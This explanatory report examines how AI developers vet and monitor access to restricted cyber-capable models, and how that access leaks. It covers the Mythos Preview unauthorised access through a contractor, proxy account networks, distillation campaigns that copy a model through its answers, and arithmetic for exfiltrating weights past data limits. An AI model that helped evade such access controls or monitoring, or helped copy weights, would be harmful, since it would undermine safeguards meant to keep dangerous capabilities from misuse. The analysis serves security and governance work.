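Anthropic offers the same models at each tier but allows different tasks. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access extends this work to systems such as power grids and those that handle transfers between banks. No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage.

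According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red to reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

Anthropic now offers individuals models that it once reserved for large organisations. An independent researcher with a paid plan can apply for the current Mythos models by proving their identity and describing their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Approved researchers get the models with Defense-tier safeguards, so they can do less with them than the Glasswing partners could with Mythos 5. A two-day check on a stranger can't go very deep, so most of the protection at this tier has to come from the remaining safeguards and monitoring.

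### Vetting step by step

The first check is on identity. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form, and then Persona, an identity-checking company, emails the organisation's contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of a bank's identity check on a new customer. OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. Individuals who apply to Anthropic show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. These checks establish that the applicant exists but provide little information about who will send the requests.

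The applicant's purpose is harder to verify. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a penetration-testing firm for any one of several credentials, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

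Most of this evidence shows skill and standing, which a skilled attacker may also have, but it does tie the account to a real name with a reputation. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several reasons for turning organisations down, including the risk that somebody could compel them to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or put them to other uses.

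Vetting also covers the applicant's own security. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and new API keys (strings of characters that let a program use an account) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, this tier also requires sign-in methods that resist phishing and no longer allows long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff.

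Applicants declare that they meet these conditions, and Anthropic's software can enforce only some of them. It keeps a workspace, a compartment within the customer's account, inactive until the key settings are right, but it cannot detect whether a background check took place. OpenAI also combines promises with technical limits. It tells Red customers to enforce single sign-on, which routes every login through the customer's own identity system, and by default it accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list.

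Staff usually don't get access as soon as their organisation is approved. An administrator first has to turn the programme on for particular people or projects, and in Daybreak many users also have to switch it on before making a request. At Anthropic's two higher tiers, only members of the team named in the application may join. If a customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the cap.

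The customer's administrator can add people up to the cap without a new application, so Anthropic vets the team but leaves the customer to vet its members. On the smaller Team plans, approval covers every user in the organisation. The analyst Litan complained to IT Brew (2025) of a related problem with OpenAI's earlier ID check for API customers, which verified organisations rather than individual users. Caps and named projects reduce this problem but don't solve it, because the administrator still chooses the users.

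Both programmes strictly limit passing access along. OpenAI prohibits reselling Daybreak, building it into products or relaying outsiders' requests to it. The exception is its partner programme, which lets approved security firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

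Anthropic allows a "managed service", in which a security firm's staff run the model and the client receives only finished, reviewed work. It also takes applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. These limits largely restrict direct use of the model to people Anthropic has approved.

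Monitoring has to catch what the application process missed, which requires someone to keep records. Under its early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic turned away organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers. Many banks and hospitals want this arrangement. Anthropic now lets organisations with an exemption use the programme without retention for internal work. In the longer term, it plans to rely on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible customers could store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI generally requires Private Safety Processing for zero-retention projects that use GPT-6 Cyber.

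Eligibility can depend on the cloud host. Anthropic says Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default, so for now only Bedrock customers exempt from data retention can join. On Google's Agent Platform, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. The same organisation may be accepted on one cloud and have to wait on another, for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness.

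Renewal is the least developed step. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme page gives an expiry date for approvals, so a customer can pass once and keep access while its owners, staff and clients change, unless something prompts a new review. Under an August 2026 version of the terms that OpenAI attached to its application form, customers must report any material change to their answers, and OpenAI can demand more documents or end access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

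Earlier approvals also carry over. Anthropic and the US government review every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth, but Glasswing members moved into that tier without reapproval for the current models. This may be reasonable for companies such as Microsoft and Apple, but for the 150 or so organisations that joined in June, it means the strictest tier relies partly on checks Anthropic made for an earlier programme.

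Vetting also delays honest applicants. Anthropic aims to review Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but high demand has pushed reviews beyond that. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days. OpenAI has been stricter, at least with individuals. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on its user forum, a support reply told an applicant that the programme allowed no retries or appeals and that staff couldn't explain a failed result, which leaves a wrongly rejected defender no way to find out what went wrong.

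OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the extra identification and information as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on the other safeguards to address the remaining misuse.

### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that only its Glasswing partners would get Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and documents it had seen. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and its members met in a Discord channel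 devoted to unreleased AI models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". On 22 April it told PYMNTS (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*) that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems, though the investigation was still under way. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* raised the possibility that the breach had exposed other Anthropic models.

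The accounts differ slightly on when the group first gained access. Bloomberg puts it on the day of the public announcement. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, citing the Guardian, puts it on the day Anthropic introduced the model to selected partners, and PYMNTS puts it just as Anthropic was announcing its plans. All three accounts are compatible with 7 April, but they leave open whether the outsiders got in before some of the partners did. The reports give only an earliest possible date for the end of the access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) stated on 23 April that the group still had access, but its source was Bloomberg, which had published two days earlier.

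The reports differ more on the contractor's role. The Next Web writes that an employee of a contractor working with Anthropic appears to have helped the group get access, "at least in part". Quiroz-Gutierrez describes this person as a member of the group and a contractor for Anthropic. eWeek, citing TechCrunch, reports that the group tried a range of methods and relied partly on the access of the person Bloomberg had interviewed, who worked for a contractor. It matters whether an insider knowingly let friends in or the others took advantage of the insider's login, because in the first case an approved user broke the rules and better passwords would not have helped.

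The reports agree more closely on how the group got in. It used a contractor's legitimate access and guessed where the model was hosted from Anthropic's past practice. Quiroz-Gutierrez traces the knowledge behind that guess to an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training work. If the reports are right, the contractor's environment could reach a model that at least some of its users weren't approved to use, and the model's protection depended partly on people not knowing its location. A system that checks every request against a list of people approved for that model would have refused the group's requests even if they had the right location.

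Anthropic doesn't seem to have noticed the access for two weeks. It said it was investigating "a report", which suggests it learned of the access from journalists, though it may have had suspicions earlier. Safeguards that screen for dangerous requests would probably have missed the group anyway. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays that the members used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. Their requests may have looked harmless even though the senders weren't authorized.

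An alert on unexpected use would have been more likely to work. Requests are suspicious, regardless of what they contain, if a contractor's environment starts sending them to a model outside its assigned work, or if most of the requests to a cybersecurity model are for other tasks. The drawbacks are closer surveillance of contractors' staff and false alarms whenever somebody takes on a new assignment.

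The other missing control was an up-to-date list of contractors and the staff at each who may use each model. Anthropic now tells customers that hire outside testers to have the testing firm submit its own application. That rule is sensible, but the contractor in this case worked for Anthropic, and a programme for vetting customers doesn't cover the developer's own suppliers. A developer would need to run the same checks on its suppliers. It would then hold names and employment details for people at many other firms, and a contractor couldn't put a new employee to work until the developer had approved them.

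David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have the model if a random Discord group did, but his only evidence was the ease of this breach. His first point is stronger, because counting partners understates how many people have access if each partner lets in dozens, and it leaves out the developer's contractors.

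### Shared and stolen credentials

A login shows only that someone has the credentials. An approved user can lend them to a colleague, and a thief can use them without the owner noticing. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to share credentials with third parties, make them responsible for everything done with them, and require them to report suspected misuse immediately. These terms give customers a reason to be careful, but the reporting requirement doesn't help OpenAI detect misuse that the customer hasn't noticed.

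OpenAI now requires individual users to have a hardware security key, a small device that confirms each login without revealing the secret it holds. Users must also register a second sign-in method, and OpenAI turns off passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery for the account. OpenAI says existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, but Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the date as 1 September. According to the article, the identity check connects a real person to the account, and the key protects that account at later logins.

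This would stop most thefts that rely on a stolen password or a fake login page. It does much less against willing sharing, because a user can log in and hand over the laptop. A developer could counter that by limiting access to employer-managed devices and sending an alert when one account is active in two places or around the clock. Anthropic requires organisation-controlled devices at its two higher tiers.

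Programs can't tap a physical security key, so they need another way to prove their identity. A conventional API key works for anyone who copies it. If keys expire after seven days, a thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, which is long enough to do damage. Anthropic is therefore moving customers towards Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and gets a short-lived credential. OpenAI's list of approved network addresses also prevents a thief from using a stolen key unless they are already inside the customer's network.

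Users give up considerable privacy to be vetted. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI's checks cover a government ID and signals such as the health of the user's device. To spot a shared account, the developer must also record when and where a named person works. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic uses Persona too and is the data controller, so it is legally in charge of how the identity data is used. Both companies therefore send security researchers, who are attractive targets for spies and criminals, to the same identity firm.

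For an individual, the delay at login is a smaller practical problem than the risk of losing every key and recovery code. OpenAI warns that someone who loses them all may be unable to recover the account.

### Resellers who hide the end user

Some intermediaries hide the end user without meaning harm. In the bank example earlier, the cloud host sees the software vendor's account and can't tell which bank employee sent the request. Other resellers hide their customers on purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial proxy services that sell access to Claude to customers Anthropic bars, including companies in China. These services run large networks of fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and open a new account whenever Anthropic closes one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the traffic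 of AI laboratories with that of unrelated customers, which made the laboratories harder to spot.

For honest resellers, the best control is to have the end user verify directly with the developer. Anthropic does this for coding tools and other products built on Claude. The platform sends the user a link, the user connects their own Anthropic account, and Anthropic decides on their application. The user's requests to Claude still go through the platform. Users can apply this way for Defense Access and Red Team Access but not for Specialized Access. The user has to identify themselves to two companies, and the platform has to reveal its customers to a supplier that may also compete with it.

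A fraudulent proxy service will not send its customers to be verified, so Anthropic has to detect it by comparing many accounts, each of which may look normal on its own. In one campaign Anthropic describes, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. This comparison is harder when a cloud host does not share its logs, and Anthropic now exchanges technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies. Innocent customers who share an office network or a payment card with a suspect may find their accounts blocked without explanation.

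Proxy networks find it harder to enter a vetted programme than to use ordinary sign-up, because 20,000 fake companies with registrations and certified staff are much harder to create than 20,000 fake accounts. But a reseller needs only one real customer who is willing to sell access. A cap on users doesn't prevent this if one seat relays requests for hundreds of people. A quota on requests would limit the damage, and requests in many unrelated styles from one seat should raise an alert.

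### Copying a model through its answers

The laboratories behind those proxies wanted to train their own weaker models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. The strong model can also write training tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts, so that the weaker model learns to earn higher grades. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. It doesn't require the strong model's weights, so an organisation with only hosted access can acquire some of the capabilities the developer was trying to keep to itself.

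In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which together produced more than 16 million exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
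| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions to suit censors |

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a model to reason.

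The attributions come from Anthropic, which used the report to argue for export controls on chips. It says it has high confidence in them, based on network addresses, request metadata and in some cases confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly by publication. The figures for accounts and exchanges are probably more reliable than the claims about who was behind them, since Anthropic can count its own traffic.

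A limit on each account would have achieved little, because 16 million exchanges spread evenly over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A limit works better on a vetted partner, because the developer can add that partner's accounts together. If a developer allowed each partner 10,000 exchanges a day, one partner would need about three and a half years to collect as much as MiniMax did, but only 15 days to match DeepSeek's total. A quota therefore obstructs bulk copying but not a small campaign with well-chosen prompts, and it would also slow down partners who scan large amounts of code.

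Alerts can cover some of the remaining gaps. Anthropic looks for signs of distillation, such as many similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability and requests that try to draw out the model's reasoning. This screening presumably stays on for members of the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes only cyber safeguards. But finding such patterns requires comparing requests over days or weeks, which conflicts with the wishes of customers who want nothing stored. Automated monitoring controlled by the customer might meet both needs, if it can still detect a campaign spread across several customers.

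The versions of Claude used in these campaigns were generally available outside the regions that Anthropic blocks. Vetting would have kept out most of the 24,000 accounts, but applicants also target the easier routes into special programmes. Anthropic says people most often exploited educational accounts, start-up organisations and security research programmes. It has since tightened verification for all three, so honest students, founders and researchers also face stricter checks.

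## Can a cloud company that hosts the weights copy them?

A cloud company that hosts a model's weights has them on its own machines and could, in principle, copy them exactly, whereas distillation gives a rival only a weaker imitation of the model. A lone technician at a well-run host would probably struggle to copy the weights unnoticed. If the company's leadership ordered the copying, the safeguards that developers describe in public probably wouldn't stop it, though the company would risk prosecution and the loss of its other customers' trust.

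### Who could reach the weights

Developers put weights on cloud partners' machines because they need the chips and the customers. Few developers own enough data centres to serve everyone, and many large customers prefer to buy a model from the cloud company that already stores their data and can run the model in their region. Claude is sold through AWS and Google Cloud in many regions, and through Microsoft's Foundry service, so copies of its weights are probably in many data centres that Anthropic doesn't run.

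According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. Anthropic also expects theft to become more tempting as it closes easier routes to its models' capabilities, such as by vetting customers more strictly and defending against distillation.

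Encryption protects weights while they are on a disk or travelling over a network. To answer a request, an ordinary server has to decrypt them, so they sit readable in its memory for as long as the model runs. (Confidential computing, which keeps them encrypted there too, is the subject of a later section.) Several groups at the host could try to take advantage of this:

- Administrators look after the software underneath the model. Some may be able to log in to the machines or give themselves permission to.
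- Data-centre staff can remove a drive or attach a device to a server, but they usually have no login and may not know which rack runs which model.
- Subcontractors who install and repair equipment can get equally close to the machines, and the host may know less about them.
- Executives rarely log in to anything, but they can give orders to everyone else, including the people who keep the access records.

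Stealing a login for the hosted model is a much smaller breach than copying its weights. In the Mythos Preview incident, according to the same commentary, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, but they never reached the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating how well weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report defines five security levels (SL), each based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

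| Level | Strongest attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | The same hackers' top-priority operations |

Developers don't publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. In a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. RAND concluded in a later report on protecting training methods that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

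There is more agreement about SL5, the highest security level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts current best practice below it. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard for SL5 data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

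When a developer uses a cloud host, its weights are only as secure as the least secure place that holds a readable copy. If a developer at SL3 sends its weights to a host at SL2, the weights are in effect protected only to SL2.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state hackers who aim at many targets at once. The standard does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

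One of the main controls is two-person authorisation. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account would still need the second person's approval.

Someone who can't open the weights may still be able to alter the software that handles them, for instance by adding a few lines that send a copy elsewhere. Change control is meant to prevent this. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on each one, and a designated team for each critical part of the code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

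Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights that would reveal an intruder who tried to open them. The web page for its safety policy still lists this plan, which dates from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026).

These controls make theft much harder for an outsider or a lone employee, but on a partner's machines they depend on the partner to enforce them. Two-person authorisation restricts only access requested through the software, so it doesn't stop a technician who attaches a device to a server. If executives order the theft, they can also order the second person to approve it.

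The standard requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the same criteria on a partner's machines, even if the partner uses different safeguards. Anthropic's report on activating ASL-3 uses stronger wording, saying that partners "must implement equivalent security controls". The controls it lists include multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, separation from other systems, protection against insider threats, audit logs and penetration tests.

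These controls are sensible, but the partner carries them all out itself, and Anthropic didn't explain how it checks them. Anthropic's list of likely attacks also leaves out theft by a cloud provider, though it includes attacks on cloud providers.

### How quickly a terabyte can leave

Anthropic considers its limit on outgoing data the most unusual of its new controls. Weights are far larger than the text a model produces, so a tight enough limit can let the answers through while slowing anyone who tries to copy the weights out.

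Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. At 1 gigabyte a second, a thief needs about 17 minutes to copy them. At 2 megabytes a second, copying them takes about 5.8 days, which gives the security team time to notice the traffic and cut it off.

The developer can't set the limit on outgoing data below the volume of legitimate answers without cutting off customers. If the model writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second and each is about four bytes, one answer uses 200 bytes a second. A site that produces 10,000 answers at once needs 2 megabytes a second for the text alone. A more popular model needs a higher limit, but its weights stay the same size, so they could be copied out faster.

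A thief who used the whole connection would block the customers' answers, and somebody would soon notice. Using a tenth of the capacity would be less conspicuous, but the theft would take 58 days. A thief with access to ten sites could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in about 14 hours at the full rate. Storing each weight with half as many bits, which often reduces quality only slightly, would halve the time.

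The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. Anthropic seems not to have noticed the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview for two weeks, which is long enough to copy 2.4 terabytes at 2 megabytes a second. But that breach was in a contractor's environment, which Anthropic presumably watched less closely than the machines that hold the weights.

In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, and it thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. That would be hard to do for a model that has to answer customers over the internet.

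Data limits do little to stop the host itself from copying the weights, because it runs the network and can raise the limit or route traffic around it. Its staff can also carry a one-terabyte drive out in a pocket.

### Does the promise cover the hosts themselves?

In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. His argument went as follows:

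1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. All three companies run Claude in large numbers of ordinary data centres, so the weights are there.
3. If a senior executive backed a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines. It could also alter the access logs, or secretly redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
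4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
5. Anthropic therefore isn't protected against a group that it promised to withstand.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in every environment, including its partners' clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton also said a policy change on 14 May 2025 had dealt with the concern. That change excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

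Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He also doubted the scenario, because he didn't think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives were likely to approve such a theft.

Much then depended on what "insider" meant. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access. Read literally, that could include an Amazon administrator. Habryka and the people he asked had taken "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which he thought was closer to his own.

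The wording mostly favours Habryka. Anthropic attached its definition to the phrase "internal employees", which would be a strange way to describe an executive at Google. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". The broader reading has some support, since Anthropic expects partners to protect themselves against insider threats and so recognises that partners have insiders.

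Later in the exchange, Karnofsky said that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people authorised to access the weights, and that he didn't know why the definition referred to systems instead. He considered partner employees with physical access but no such authorisation to be in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

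| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | What follows for theft by a host |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff (Habryka) | The host's staff and executives are in scope. Anthropic has to withstand a theft ordered from the top of a host. |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to systems that process the weights (literal wording) | Many of the host's administrators and technicians are out of scope. Anthropic can keep its promise more easily, but the promise covers much less. |
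| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Technicians without authorisation are in scope, so Anthropic has to be able to stop somebody who can open the machine. Executives may or may not be, depending on whom Anthropic has authorised. |

The literal reading could exclude many people. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, though he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and he expected most of the people who met the definition to work at Anthropic. A broad exclusion also weakens protection against outsiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account.

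Karnofsky sees the main question as technical, namely whether someone with physical access but no authorisation can get the weights out. One participant in the discussion pointed to AWS's Nitro servers, which AWS designed so that no employee, however senior, can reach a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He added that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the measures a data centre would need against physical attacks, and that most of those measures weren't yet standard practice.

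Nitro is good evidence that a lone administrator would struggle to copy the weights. It is weaker evidence against Habryka's scenario, in which the thieves can open the machine and their superiors help cover up the theft. On Bedrock, an Amazon team, not Anthropic, also owns the account that holds the working copy of the weights. Keeping other Amazon staff out of that account protects the weights from them, but not necessarily from that team.

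Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. To show how the incentives could change, he imagined a company with 30% of its share price dependent on having the best model. If theft raised its chance of having that model by ten percentage points, the expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected loss would exceed that gain only if discovery cost the company more than 30% of its value.

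One critic objected that copying the weights would not be a business calculation, because the executives would face prison and the company criminal prosecution. Those penalties are a strong deterrent. Habryka replied that Volkswagen took a similar risk for a smaller gain when it cheated on emissions tests. A host could also profit from studying a rival's model without selling it, so customers might see no sign of the theft.

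Habryka has the better case on what Anthropic promised, but Karnofsky is probably right that the scenario added little to the danger Anthropic had in mind. ASL-3 mainly addresses people with basic technical training who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reasoned that this danger depends on many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause that. It also left out the ten or so best-resourced non-state groups because it expected the model to add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning could also apply to a cloud company with advanced models of its own. Habryka didn't call the arrangement particularly reckless, and complained mainly that Anthropic wasn't doing what it had promised in its policy.

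This reasoning doesn't apply well to a staged release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, which could end if an attacker got one stolen copy.

### What was left of the promise in 2026

Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version contains neither the definition of an insider nor the clause on third-party environments. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. The policy lets it change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust and it publishes updates in its Risk Reports.

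The requirement for equivalent controls at partners may still apply under this general promise, since it was part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic described in 2025, but the policy no longer explicitly states it. The policy does require the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships. This review is internal, and the public can't see it or the contracts.

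Anthropic asks for more in its recommendations to the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following alone. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly at SL4 and controls on insiders, including a company's chief executive. It makes an exception for companies that all belong to a credible safety regime, which wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If a developer and its cloud host both belonged to such a regime, the developer could stop treating the host as a likely thief, even if the two competed. This would be reasonable if the regime monitored its members closely, but not if it relied on their word.

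According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic still counts corporate espionage as in scope and sophisticated insiders as out of scope, so the ambiguity Habryka found remains. Anthropic also concedes that no leading developer, including itself, can currently protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers. It lists ten controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, but has blacked out its caveats to six of them, and readers can't tell which six.

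Other developers have made broader promises. According to AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety commitments, Google DeepMind recommends security between SL2 and SL4 depending on what a model can do, with SL4 for models that can do AI research almost without humans. The blog found no details that would make these plans credible, and it judged OpenAI's security commitments to be around SL2 or slightly better. Such promises help protect partner-hosted weights only if the developer also applies them on the partner's machines. A developer that depends on another company's data centres needs to say whether it does, while Google has less need to for models it runs in its own.

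An outsider can't establish who at a host can open the weights, what the contracts require, or whether the developer sees the records of who enters the server rooms. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had access to the cameras or to logs that the host couldn't alter. He argued that even with both, Anthropic would struggle to verify the host's claims about where the machines were and what the cameras covered.

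Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, because the details would help a thief. An independent auditor could examine them in confidence. But Anthropic could state in one sentence whether its definition of an insider includes a host's staff and executives, without giving attackers useful information.

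## What happens when licensees receive weights they can copy?

A licensee receives the weights file from the developer, so it doesn't have to copy the weights in secret, as a cloud host would if it wanted them for itself. After that, only the licence, and sometimes a hidden mark in the file, discourages the licensee from passing it on. Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model known as Miqu both leaked after their developers distributed them this way, and neither company got its weights back. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 has had no widely reported leak in about two years.

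### LLaMA was public within a week

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It intended the models for academic researchers, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society, and decided on applications for access case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial use, mainly research, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to a Meta statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

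On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread quickly, and CyberScoop reported that someone had posted a proposal on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link there. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still believed in its release strategy.

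Meta also sent takedown requests. On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository it accused of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 in total, but restored the content after somebody filed a counter-notice. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, relaying a report by Business Insider, found no sign that Meta had taken further legal action.

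Meta dropped case-by-case approval with its next model, Llama 2, which it released in July 2023 to almost anyone who accepted the licence. The licence also allowed most businesses to use the model. The leak may have contributed to Meta's decision, but the company already favoured openness more than its main rivals did.

### Miqu came from a customer's employee

The next model to leak came from Mistral. To start work quickly with a few selected customers, the company retrained Llama 2 and gave them the resulting model. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it as miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model scored close to GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on one benchmark.

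Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was his company's. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that it stored each weight in fewer bits to run on smaller machines. Mensch didn't name the customer or the employee, or describe the terms they had broken. He said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the restrictions may have been fairly loose.

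Mistral does not seem to have asked for the files back. Mensch commented under the Hugging Face post that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no plan to remove the files. He could joke about it because the model was old and he was promising better ones.

A takedown would soon have had several targets anyway. One user converted the compressed weights back to a 16-bit format. Another stacked three overlapping 40-layer blocks from that conversion, turning an 80-layer model into one with 120 layers, according to the recipe published with *miqu 1 103b GGUF*. The larger model's creator credited Mistral and recommended the company's newer official models.

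### AlphaFold 3 is still available only on request

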